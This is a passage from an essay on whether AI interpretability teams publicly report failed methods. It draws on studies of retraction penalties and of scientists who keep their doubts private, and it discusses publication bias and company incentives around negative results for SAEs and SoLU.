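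Doubting the finding made Romberg seem more honest and well-meaning, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale. It had no significant effect on how competent he seemed or how credible people expected his future research to be. Reforms had a much larger effect, with people rating that credibility about 2.9 if he planned none and between 4.2 and 4.3 if he planned some or many. In the second study, self-criticism helped largely because people disliked a Romberg who expressed no doubts. This gives some support to the idea that a visible change in a team's work does more than an apology to win trust, whether or not the team deserves it.

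*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined 1,423 retractions from all fields of science, including 312 (22 per cent) that the authors had reported themselves. For authors with a single retraction, it compared citations of their earlier papers with citations of similar papers by other people. When the authors hadn't reported the problem, their earlier papers were losing 12.5 per cent of their annual citations five or more years after the retraction, but there was no significant loss when they had.

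The retracted paper itself lost more than 80 per cent of its citations either way. Lu and colleagues warn that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, so self-reporting might not be what protected the authors. The result also may not extend to failures that don't lead to a retraction. *Self-correction in science* (2022) reports that retraction cuts a paper's citations to less than half, while a failed replication seems to have much less effect, if any. The interpretability reports resemble failed replications more than retractions, and SoLU's headline result is still cited, which fits this pattern.

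*Opening the black box of article retractions* (2024) surveyed authors who had retracted work because of mistakes in handling data. Some praised their colleagues and journals for being supportive. Others heard from peers that they were sabotaging themselves. Some swore never to request another retraction, and one tells students never to admit errors.

### Company laboratories

These studies apply only partly to AI companies. They mostly concern individual academics, and many use fictional scientists whom participants know almost nothing about. None measured what happens to someone's pay, promotion or project after a negative report. In a company, managers make those decisions and can also decide whether to publish. Approval from outside readers might not help a researcher whose employer finds the result embarrassing.

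Reporting may also be easier in some company teams. Google DeepMind's researchers could move to other projects, while an academic whose grant depends on a method may not have that option. Neither SAEs nor SoLU was its company's main product, so a company's report of a failed interpretability method is a poor guide to whether it would report a serious fault in a commercial model.

The reception of the March 2025 post was consistent with the surveys. A moderator promoted it in the forum discussion where Marks raised his objections, praising it for combining negative results, a change of direction and a well-judged account of how far the change went. But this reaction came from an online community with a strong interest in AI safety, and the team that wrote the post was already prominent.

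### Failures nobody published

The comparison table includes only failures that became public, so it can't show how often interpretability teams report their failures. If a team tests ten methods, finds that six don't work and reports only two of those failures, readers can't tell that four are missing.

The best figures on how often researchers keep doubts about their own findings private come from a survey of 316 scientists by Rohrer and colleagues. Forty-four per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14 per cent weren't sure. Respondents were asked about the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17 per cent of those cases were on the public record. The survey went out through social media and mailing lists, mostly to psychologists, so the exact rate may not hold even for psychology.

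If that publication rate held for interpretability, the eight cases in the table would imply about 39 unpublished ones. That number is only an illustration. Interpretability teams have more outlets for small results than most psychologists do, which should raise the rate, but company researchers may need permission to publish, which could lower it.

Among scientists who had lost confidence in a finding but kept quiet about it, 68 per cent didn't feel sure enough that the finding was wrong, and 46 per cent thought it had attracted too little attention to need correcting. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, a quarter had no suitable place to publish, and 24 per cent mentioned how others might perceive their loss of confidence. If interpretability researchers are similar, the failures that go unreported mostly involve unclear results or little-known methods, and the published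 cases would make failures look more clear-cut than they are.

Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was" shows how easily a failure can go unreported. Most of it is unpublished, and outsiders know about it largely from a podcast about three years later.

Unpublished failures also distort the delays. Suppose a team publishes three failures after 5, 10 and 15 months, and has kept a fourth to itself for three years. Readers would calculate an average delay of 10 months, and that average won't change if the fourth is never published. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than the time failures generally take to come out.

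The cases are also not independent. Chris Olah or Neel Nanda was an author on five of the eight negative reports, and both had worked on the SoLU paper with Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. The record may partly reflect the habits of a few people and the researchers they have trained, which would make it a poor guide to what other laboratories do.

Measuring how often teams report failures would require a list of the tests they had started, made before the results were known. The closest thing in this record is from May 2023, when Anthropic stated in advance what would count against dictionary learning. If the team had then published nothing, readers would at least have known that a result was missing.
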